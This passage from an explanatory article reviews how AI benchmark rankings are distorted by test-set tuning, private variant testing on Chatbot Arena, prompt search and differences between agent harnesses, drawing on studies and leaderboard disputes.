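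The similar errors that Mania and colleagues measured also make it less likely that one model outscores another by luck. All 66 of their ImageNet classifiers were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, and those images can't favour one model over another. Models were also similar when an automatic search chose new network designs from earlier results, with twenty randomly chosen designs agreeing on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. By Mania and colleagues' bound, that similarity lets developers safely score about ten times as many models as the standard calculation allows.

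*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that a test with many classes is harder to overfit, and Schneider and colleagues note that their own results fit this. Random guesses on yes-or-no questions are right about half the time, so a score slightly above 50% reveals something about many answers at once. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, nearly every random guess is wrong, so a score reveals less. Most GLUE tasks have only two classes, so the reassuring results on ImageNet may not carry over to them. Mania and colleagues also leave open whether their similarity result holds outside image classification.

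### A direct test with 36,000 models

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) was the first paper to isolate what happens when every model in a comparison is tuned on the test set.

Some well-known work has tuned on the data it reported. ImageNet's validation set often stands in for the hidden test set, and the published code for three image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels the validation set "test". The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used programming library, scores a model on that set after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version. On GLUE, BERT's developers picked settings by the validation score, and on the smaller tasks they restarted training several times and kept the best run. RoBERTa's developers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported scores on the same set.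 Choosing on the validation set is ordinary tuning when the reported results come from GLUE's own server. It becomes test-set tuning when a paper reports its validation scores or compares them with another paper's.

Fregonara and colleagues compared eight models on each of five benchmarks. Two were CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, a small artificial digit-recognition task. The other three were the GLUE tasks RTE, MRPC and CoLA (a grammar test), where the models included BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and a small DeBERTaV3.

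The researchers ran 30 separate searches of 30 random trials for each model, training 36,000 models in total. Each search had its own random split of the data into training, validation and test sets, and the trials varied the learning rate, the random seed and a few other settings. From the 30 models trained in each search, the researchers picked the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The difference between these two models' test scores is the inflation from test-set tuning.

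In the table, "tuned alone" means that one model is tuned on the test set while the other seven are tuned on validation data. Both columns count the models that moved up at least one place when ranked by average score over the 30 searches.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Moved up when tuned alone | Moved up when all were tuned |
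|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 1.76 to 2.54 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.75 to 2.73 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.21 to 1.41 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Tuning one model alone on the test set changed its rank in 18 of 40 cases. Tuning all the models on the test set changed a model's rank in two cases and left the top model the same on all five benchmarks. On RTE, for example, BERT scored 67.85% and came fifth when tuned on validation data. When it alone was tuned on the test set, it rose to 69.60% and passed ALBERT, at 68.35%, and XLNet, at 68.53%. But when those two were also tuned on the test set, they scored 70.03% and 70.45%, and BERT was fifth again.

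Tuning on the test set inflates scores on that set, but the gain doesn't carry over to new data. Fregonara and colleagues retested their selected CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy, and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%.

For 35 of the 40 models, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's score from one search to the next. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that test-set tuning does no more damage than ordinary variation. This comparison understates the harm of test-set tuning, because noise goes in both directions and averages out over repeated runs, while inflation always raises the score. Part of the noise also comes from drawing a new test set for each search, whereas models on a real leaderboard share one.

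The two swaps come from averages over 30 searches, whereas a leaderboard normally shows one result per model. Within a single search, switching all eight models from validation tuning to test tuning reversed an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs, depending on the benchmark. Between two different searches, both tuned on validation data, 2.5 to 7.2 pairs reversed. So tuning every model on the test set changed the order about half as much as repeating the whole experiment with new data and seeds.

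### When equal misuse stops being equal

Tuning on the test set makes two models swap places only if the lower one gains more than the higher one, by more than the gap between them. This happened twice in the experiment. On CoLA, DistilBERT trailed XLNet by 0.14 points and gained 0.49 points more. On MRPC, ELECTRA trailed MobileBERT by 0.30 points and gained 0.33 points more. On RTE, DistilBERT gained 1.55 points more than RoBERTa but did not pass it, because it was more than 14 points behind.

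Tuning every model on the test set with the same number of trials mostly preserves their order, because similar models face the same questions, tend to miss the same hard examples and so gain similar amounts. On RTE and MRPC, however, weaker models gained slightly more, so test-set tuning shrank the gaps between models by about 9%. That rarely matters when neighbouring models are a point or more apart, but it can matter at the top of a crowded leaderboard such as SWE-bench Verified.

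Gains also differ when tuning budgets differ. Suppose two equally good models are both tuned on the test set, and luck gives each trial's score a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of 30 trials will be about 1.6 points too high on average, and the best of 300 about 2.3 points. The developer with more trials gets a lead of 0.7 points without a better model. Fregonara and colleagues gave every model exactly 30 trials, but real leaderboards don't enforce equal budgets.

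The paper acknowledges other limits. Random search doesn't learn from earlier scores, so it is a weak way to exploit a test set. The searches closed at most 9.6% of the gap between a model's ordinary score and the score of a model trained directly on the test answers. Hand tuning or adaptive software might close more. The experiment also left out regression, the larger GLUE tasks and large language models. Developers of today's language models can change the training data and prompts as well as the hyperparameters, so they have more ways to fit a benchmark than the experiment allowed.

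The experiment clearly supports the ban on comparing a test-tuned model with rivals tuned on validation data. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues, in which a model deliberately tuned on the test set reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. They suggest that researchers competing with test-tuned results could also tune on the test set and say so. This only works if the earlier papers describe the tuning and give the number of trials, and most leave out the number of trials.

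Rankings hold up better than scores when a test set is misused. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) asks why benchmarks have driven progress despite such flaws. According to the book's published description, he finds that their main scientific contribution is to rank models, not to measure any one model. Hardt warns that test scores are especially misleading when they compare machines with people. This comparison is always unequal, because human scores are never tuned on the test set. In July 2019, GLUE's top system beat the estimated human score by 1.3 points, about as much as test-set tuning added on MRPC, although GLUE's server made that kind of tuning harder.

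Leaderboards based on live human votes have no fixed answers to leak, but a developer who can test many private variants there and publish only the best still gets an inflated score compared with rivals who can't.

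## What happens when some developers can test more versions than others?

Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case of unequal testing. Its organisers let developers test unreleased models on live voters and publish a score only for the version they release. In early 2025 Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the site, while researchers who looked for private tests by academic laboratories found none.

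### How votes become ratings

Visitors to the site, now called Arena, compare answers from two unnamed models that the site chooses. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), they vote by pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learn the models' names only afterwards.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating R and predicts each result from the gap between two ratings:

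P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings are each predicted to win half the votes between them. A 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%. Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A won 60 of 100 votes against B, and B won 60 of 100 against C. Each result fits a gap of about 70 points, so the software puts A about 140 points above C. It predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

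Ratings near the top are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model won only 58% of the time against the 20th. That works out to a gap of 56 rating points, or about three points per place on average.

### Publishing the best of many versions

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If a model is compared with models of similar strength whose ratings are already known precisely, its rating has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

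The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a competitor's results are an unbiased sample of how it performs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) shows why this assumption fails when a developer tests several versions and publishes only the one with the highest rating. The winner's curse inflates that rating, but not the rating of a rival who tested only one version.

By the best-of-n formula, a developer who tests 27 equally good versions with 1,000 votes each will publish a rating about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes each, the rating will be about 13 points too high. At three points per place, these errors would move the model up about seven places and four places, respectively.

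### The Llama 4 episode

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model rose to second place on Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that this confused users, who did not find the model better than those ranked below it. One likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which was slightly different from the one it gave the public.

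In a response that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, Arena wrote that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the public version of Maverick to the site and promised to update its policies.

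Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had been testing many more versions than the one on the leaderboard.

### Counting the hidden versions

Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering 2 million battles (Arena's term for paired comparisons) and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them by collecting about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asking each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company.

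"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, and 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. The method can attribute some models to the wrong company. The count also covers the run-up to Llama 4, so it probably understates testing by companies that launched models at other times.

The researchers had a stake in the outcome. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, which makes language models and had submitted several to Arena. The researchers say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than rivals' proprietary models.

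### How large is the gain?

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose versions had an average true rating of 1200 and measured how the best rating grew with the number of versions tested. The May 2025 revision of their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

The 50-point figure is the current one. In the first edition, the researchers drew ratings directly from a normal distribution. Arena's organisers objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this method left out the Bradley-Terry model and made the result depend entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen. The revised main text describes a new simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. The box appears to be left over from the first edition. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The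 Leaderboard Illusion* gives neither figure.

The 50-point gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ. For the best of 20 versions to average 50 points above the mean, the versions' ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Chance in the voting accounts for a standard deviation of only 11 points after 1,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain comes from finding a version that voters really prefer.

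The researchers also ran two experiments on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

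The confidence intervals extended roughly 20 points either side of each score, and slightly more for the top one. Two identical models with these errors would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap could easily be chance. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests a real difference between the two larger models. Each experiment had only one pair, so the results show that a second submission can gain several places, but not how much it gains on average.

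### Unequal access to vote data

Testing more versions also gives a developer more data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three. Developers whose models run on another company's servers had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models.

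Arena also showed some models far more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka. Singh and colleagues estimate that over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tests whether training on Arena data helps by comparing three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differ only in the share of training examples taken from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each version against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The gain on Arena-style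 prompts therefore looks like benchmark-specific tuning, although three training runs are too few to rule out noise in the small MMLU differences.

Of Arena's prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so tuning a model on one month's data can also help it win votes the next month.

Retiring models can also distort the rankings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep ratings based on the prompts users sent while they were active. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, also changed the final order of the other three.

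### The organisers' reply

Arena published a point-by-point response, denying that it had a secret policy and saying that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The policy page from LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, supports much of this. The policy allows developers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels, after which the organisers will share the results privately and remove the model. The page does not mention testing many versions at once, and Arena promised to state that explicitly.

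Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for and that larger companies submit more because they build more. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That count contradicts the claim that Cohere lacked access by then, but Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only after asking Arena about something else in November 2024.

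Arena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. The 8.8% figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The revised paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the share. Arena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to improve the site for visitors.

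Arena dismissed the training experiment because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge rather than human votes. Singh and colleagues had defended the choice by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena's human rankings. That correlation describes models in general and may not hold for one trained on Arena data.

Arena responded that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so their scores are not evidence of different performance. This is correct, but it doesn't solve the problem for a ranking. Hays and colleagues note that Arena did not allow tied ranks when they wrote, so two identical models had to occupy different places, and a developer could keep the higher one.

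The organisers mainly argued that pre-release testing is good for everyone, because developers and the public both gain from early feedback. They said a benchmark should help people find the best model. In a statement reported by The Decoder, they called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. They added that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, because new votes keep arriving and remove the effect of luck. In their simulation, based on real Arena data, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each raised the best score by only about 11 points.

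That estimate of 11 points is plausible, since the standard error of 6 points used above would give a gain of about 14. Near the top of the table, 11 points would still move a model up almost four places. How quickly the gain shrinks depends on what Arena does with the votes from the private test. If Arena keeps 3,000 of them in the total, 3,000 new votes only halve the gain. Hays and colleagues point out that if Arena rates the released model on new votes alone, developers gain nothing from lucky votes in private testing.

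New votes won't correct the ranking of a version that appeals to Arena's voters but is no better elsewhere. New voters would probably have liked the customised Maverick as much as earlier ones did. A developer who can try 27 versions is more likely to find such a model than one who tries a single version, and that model's lead will last. Arena counts such a lead as a real improvement, while Singh and colleagues see it as an advantage that comes from access to the test. Their objection is stronger for readers who want to use the model for something other than Arena-style chat.

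### What outsiders can and can't correct

Even if Arena published the number of hidden versions, readers could not correct for luck using that number alone, because the versions of one model resemble each other. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to provide convincing evidence that the developer has a better model. Using Meta's 27 versions as an example, they found that this many similar versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated.

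Their calculation applies most directly to fixed benchmarks, where all versions answer the same questions. On Arena, each version collects its own votes, so the luck in each version's score is probably closer to independent, and testing 27 versions may give a developer nearly 27 independent chances at a lucky score.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face table, ranked models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. Among 394 pairs of neighbouring entries, only three leads passed an ordinary significance test, before any allowance for hidden versions. Hidden testing therefore matters mainly for the few leads large enough to pass that test. The first-placed entry's lead was one of the three, but whether it would still pass after allowing for 27 hidden versions depended on how similar those versions were, which only the developer could know.

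Developers can also gain from extra versions without any private testing. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough votes and enough models, releasing a second copy of a competitive model improves its developer's chance of finishing first. Each copy gets its own votes, so it has its own chance of coming first. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies, its chance rises to 10 in 19, or 53%.

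In simulations that treated Arena's ratings from January 2026 as the true ones, adding a single copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger on specialised leaderboards, such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer.

Hays and colleagues propose making each developer rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. A developer that submits two identical copies has to choose the favourite before seeing the votes, so a lucky second copy can't rise above the first. Arena doesn't need to know which models are copies. The method can make the leaderboard less accurate if developers rank their models wrongly, so Hays and colleagues also propose a variant that ignores a developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate the models.

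### The rules in late 2026

Arena has changed its rules several times since the dispute. In May 2025, the organisation, then called LMArena, began explicitly allowing developers to test multiple private versions. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until the score received 2,000 fresh votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag on September 18, 2025 for any model that its developer had tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of versions. Arena no longer gives a fixed number of fresh votes, saying only that there must be "enough".

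Arena sets out its current rules in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, and an undated later edition, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The table compares these rules with the five changes Singh and colleagues asked for.

| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no retraction | The developer of an unreleased model gets the results privately and may withdraw the model. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score. |
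| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Developers may test multiple versions, "subject to our system's constraints". |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are no longer available, that have a newer version, or that cost more and score worse than several rivals. There are no quotas. |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. |
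| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list. |

A developer can test many versions of a model on Arena and publish only one. According to Arena's help page, a codenamed model's score joins the public table only if the model meets both the developer's own criteria for release and Arena's requirements. The policy does not require the developer to reveal how many versions it tested or how the others scored.

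Since the Maverick episode, Arena has added checks that the rated model is the one the public gets. A developer may have a score on the leaderboard before the official release only if it makes the model available on Arena and commits publicly to a general release within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the rated and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

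Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes, although it says it typically collects more. In May 2025 it tested public models until they had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the ranking was already clear. The random error in a rating based on 1,000 votes is about 1.7 times as large as in one based on 3,000, so a developer who compares many versions with only 1,000 votes each can gain more than the 11 points that Arena estimated.

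Arena's written rules have moved toward more even sampling. The May 2025 rules gave new models five times the standard weight until they had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models three times the standard weight. The April 2026 edition still mentioned extra exposure for new and leading models, but the later edition does not. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80% of battles. Arena adjusts its calculation for unequal sampling to keep ratings unbiased, but this does not even out the data that developers receive. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

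## How much of a rank comes from the prompt and software around the model?

Developers who test private variants on Arena usually change the model. They can also keep the same model and change its prompt, its tools or the compute it uses on each question. On agent benchmarks, these changes have sometimes moved a score more than switching models did.

### What a developer can tune around a fixed model

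The simplest thing to change is the wording of the prompt. Each software library that runs GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, has its own prompt template. Researchers writing for Epoch AI, which runs and tracks AI benchmarks, tried different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how much a model's answers vary) with one open-weight model. Its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions the spread could be due to chance. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks with the software behind HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. Structured prompts raised scores by 6% on average and changed the order of the models on five of the seven benchmarks.

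Some of those prompts included worked examples, which a program chose by scoring many combinations and keeping the best. Asking the model to reason step by step improved scores the most for its cost, and the search added little to that gain.

An agent's score also depends on its tools. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that adding a code-search helper raised models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, by 2.1 to 2.2 points. That was enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

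The harness's control loop determines what text the model receives at each step and when the work stops. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran one model on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two versions of a harness. One kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the conversation grew and intervened when the model stalled or repeated itself. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Lewis limited the model to 20,480 tokens (word pieces) at a time, far less than most current models accept, so the gain would probably be smaller in normal use.

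Harnesses also differ in how they retry or continue after something goes wrong. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that the harness OpenCode did not continue a response that had hit its length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to go on. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of OpenCode's attempts at 447 SWE-bench Verified tasks ended at that limit, and 33 of those failed.

A system can also make several attempts in parallel and submit one. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark that Epoch AI also tracks, each system attempts every task four times. The main score, pass@1, is the share of all attempts that succeed. The leaderboard also gives pass@4, which usually means the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, pass@4 would be 97%, but the real gain is smaller because attempts tend to fail on the same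 hard tasks. Pass@4 is also an upper limit for a system that submits one of its four attempts, because the system has to choose without seeing the answer key.

Reasoning effort sets how much a model works through a problem before it answers. DeepSWE lists a model once for each effort setting, so one model can take several places in the table.

### Paying more for each answer

Extra reasoning and parallel attempts are a form of tuning, but users pay for them every time they run the system, while a developer pays for a hyperparameter search once. Someone who uses the same model with less reasoning or fewer attempts shouldn't expect the leaderboard score.

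Time and hardware limits affect scores too. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with the same Claude model and harness under six different limits on computing resources. The success rate rose as the limits loosened. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an experiment with a 20-minute limit, in which 22 of the 81 runs that hit the limit had already produced a correct solution. Whether those runs count as successes depends on the organiser's rules.

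Using more tokens does not reliably raise a model's score. In one comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in a harness that used 256.9 million input tokens and 57.8% in one that used 3.9 million.

Making several attempts at each task is also different from running the whole benchmark several times. If a system makes four attempts and picks one without the answer key, any gain is real, and users can get it too by paying for the extra attempts. If a developer runs the benchmark ten times and publishes the best run, the gain is only luck. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. By the best-of-n formula, the best of the ten would be expected to score at least 2.3 points above the average.

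### Searching for a prompt and reporting the winner

A prompt search is also subject to the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a correction, starting with a definition of what the score should measure. Suppose a developer searches for a prompt with tuning budget B on a sample of questions D, then uses the prompt the search returns, â(B; D). The target is

θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))]

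where W is a new question and μ is the prompt's expected score on it. The average covers new questions, the samples the developer might have drawn and the randomness of the search. θ(B) is therefore the score to expect from the whole procedure of searching and then using the result, and not the score of one prompt that happened to win.

Estimating θ(B) directly would require repeating the search many times, so the researchers measure something narrower. They run one search, keep a shortlist of its prompts, and randomly split a separate pool of questions into two halves. They score each prompt on the first half and give better ones more weight, then compute the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half. They do this for ten random splits and average the results. Within each split, they never use the same question both to weight the prompts and to compute the weighted average.

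They tried this on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 open-weight models and four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. They ran both random search and DSPy, a program that optimises prompts. Each row of the table covers 44 cases, one for each combination of model and budget. In each case, they checked whether tuning beat the default prompt and compared the answer with a reference.

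| Subject and search | Best-prompt score agrees with reference | Repeated splits agree with reference | Best-prompt score above reference (points) | Best prompt on held-out half above reference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| Law, random search | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 | 1.90 | 1.17 |
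| Law, DSPy | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 1.01 | 0.08 |

In one case, Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt. The best prompt from a DSPy search with 1.5 million tokens scored 21.4%, but the repeated-split estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning didn't help.

The reference makes the correction look better than it is. It applies the same weighting rule to the same scores, but with 100,000 random splits instead of ten, so the repeated-split estimate is almost certain to be close to it. The rule also gives the prompts nearly equal weights. A prompt that gets 35% right receives only about 5% more weight than one that gets 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average score of the whole shortlist, and a developer who deploys the single best prompt can expect to score higher than the reference.

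For the last column of the table, the researchers picked one prompt using half of the questions and scored it on the other half, so luck in the selection did not raise the score. The result was still up to 2.25 points above the reference. Only the remaining 0.7 to 0.9 points of the best-prompt excess look like luck. With random search, most of the excess comes from a real advantage of the best prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison mixes this advantage with luck. The experiment clearly shows that the reporting rule can change whether tuning appears to help, but it is weaker evidence that the usual rule is wrong as often as the table suggests.

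### Harnesses and near-ties on SWE-bench

For agents, the largest body of evidence comes from public leaderboards. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 254 submissions to SWE-bench, 134 of them to SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues had to work out the model and harness behind each entry, and only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions gave a single usable model name.

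Among models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 78 of the 500 tasks, or 15.6 percentage points. Among harnesses that appeared with at least two models, the median gap between a harness's best and worst scores was 60 tasks, or 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 tasks.

Some pairs of harnesses swapped places when the model changed. Switching between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, reversed the order of Agentless and a harness from the software company EPAM, and shifted the gap between them by about 75 tasks. So no fixed correction for the harness could turn this leaderboard into a ranking of models.

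These figures don't show that the harness matters more than the model. Teams chose what to submit, and they differ in skill, effort and timing. Many also adjust a harness to suit one model, so a high score may reflect months of engineering more than a good design. Three submissions that paired EPAM's harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so scores can vary widely even when the model and the harness's name stay the same. The gap between the best and worst scores also widens as more teams try a model, because more attempts make extreme scores more likely.

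The scores at the top of the table are too close to rank the entries, as Xu and colleagues also found. The two entries tied for first place solved the same 378 of the 500 tasks, both missed 86, and each solved 18 that the other missed. All of the top ten entries solved the same 285 tasks and missed the same 51, so only the other 164 can separate them. Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 tasks but differed in score by only one task. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The same significance test found differences in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores.

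First and thirtieth place on SWE-bench Verified are 8.8 points apart, little more than half the typical gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses.

### Controlled comparisons of harnesses

Experiments that run the same models through several harnesses on the same tasks remove the differences between teams. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) and *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made harnesses, as did Liu and Han. Zhang and colleagues built three of their own, ranging from a simple one with no retries or checks on the model's work to an elaborate one that checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

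| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Gap between harnesses, same model (points) | Gap between models, same harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 2 models, 3 harnesses | 50 command-line tasks | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 8.5 to 13.0 | 2.5 to 5.0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 harnesses | 274 office and software tasks | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for one | 10.9 to 45.6 |
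| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 harnesses | 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | about 4 to 14 | about 51 to 60 |

The comparison between the last two columns depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues picked three models with similar scores and deliberately built one weak harness, and found that harnesses mattered more. Liu and Han used models of very different ability and three finished products, and found that models mattered more. Neither result settles which matters more in general.

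Zhang and colleagues also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200.

Only Liu and Han compared the effect of switching harness with the variation between repeated runs. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Switching model changed 26%. On 445 other SWE-bench Verified tasks, they compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a single command-line tool. Averaged over four models, the two harnesses' scores differed by 0.2 points.

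A single run could have been misleading. In the first of two runs on the 445 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some pairings of model and harness did make a difference. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of the cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

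Yao and colleagues also found that scores depend on how models and harnesses are paired. They tested a larger set of models but ran each combination only once. Six of their seven harnesses gave the best score for at least one model. Kimi-K3 ranked ninth of ten in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode. The top rank varied less, with GPT-5.6 Sol first in six of the seven harnesses.

They then checked whether choosing a harness for each model improves results, by picking each model's best harness on some tasks and testing the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the mean score by at most 0.14 points, so most of the apparent advantage of a model's best harness did not carry over to new tasks. But the share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

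Yao and colleagues also found that stronger models vary less from one harness to another. That may help explain why the SWE-bench analysis, which covers submissions from 2023 to 2025, shows bigger gaps than Liu and Han found with mature harnesses and mostly newer models.

Costs vary more than scores between harnesses. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their success rates were at most eight points apart. Part of the gap in token use may come from differences in how harnesses count tokens. Liu and Han, who priced every run from its own token counts, found cost differences from under 10% to about fourfold, depending on the model.

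### One common harness or each developer's best system?

Epoch AI's researchers recommend comparing models with a standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent, and using leading products, such as Claude Code, to find out what AI can do at its best. They warn that customising the harness for each model risks tuning to the benchmark. When a leaderboard mixes the two kinds of entry, readers can't be sure whether it compares models or shows the best that AI can do.

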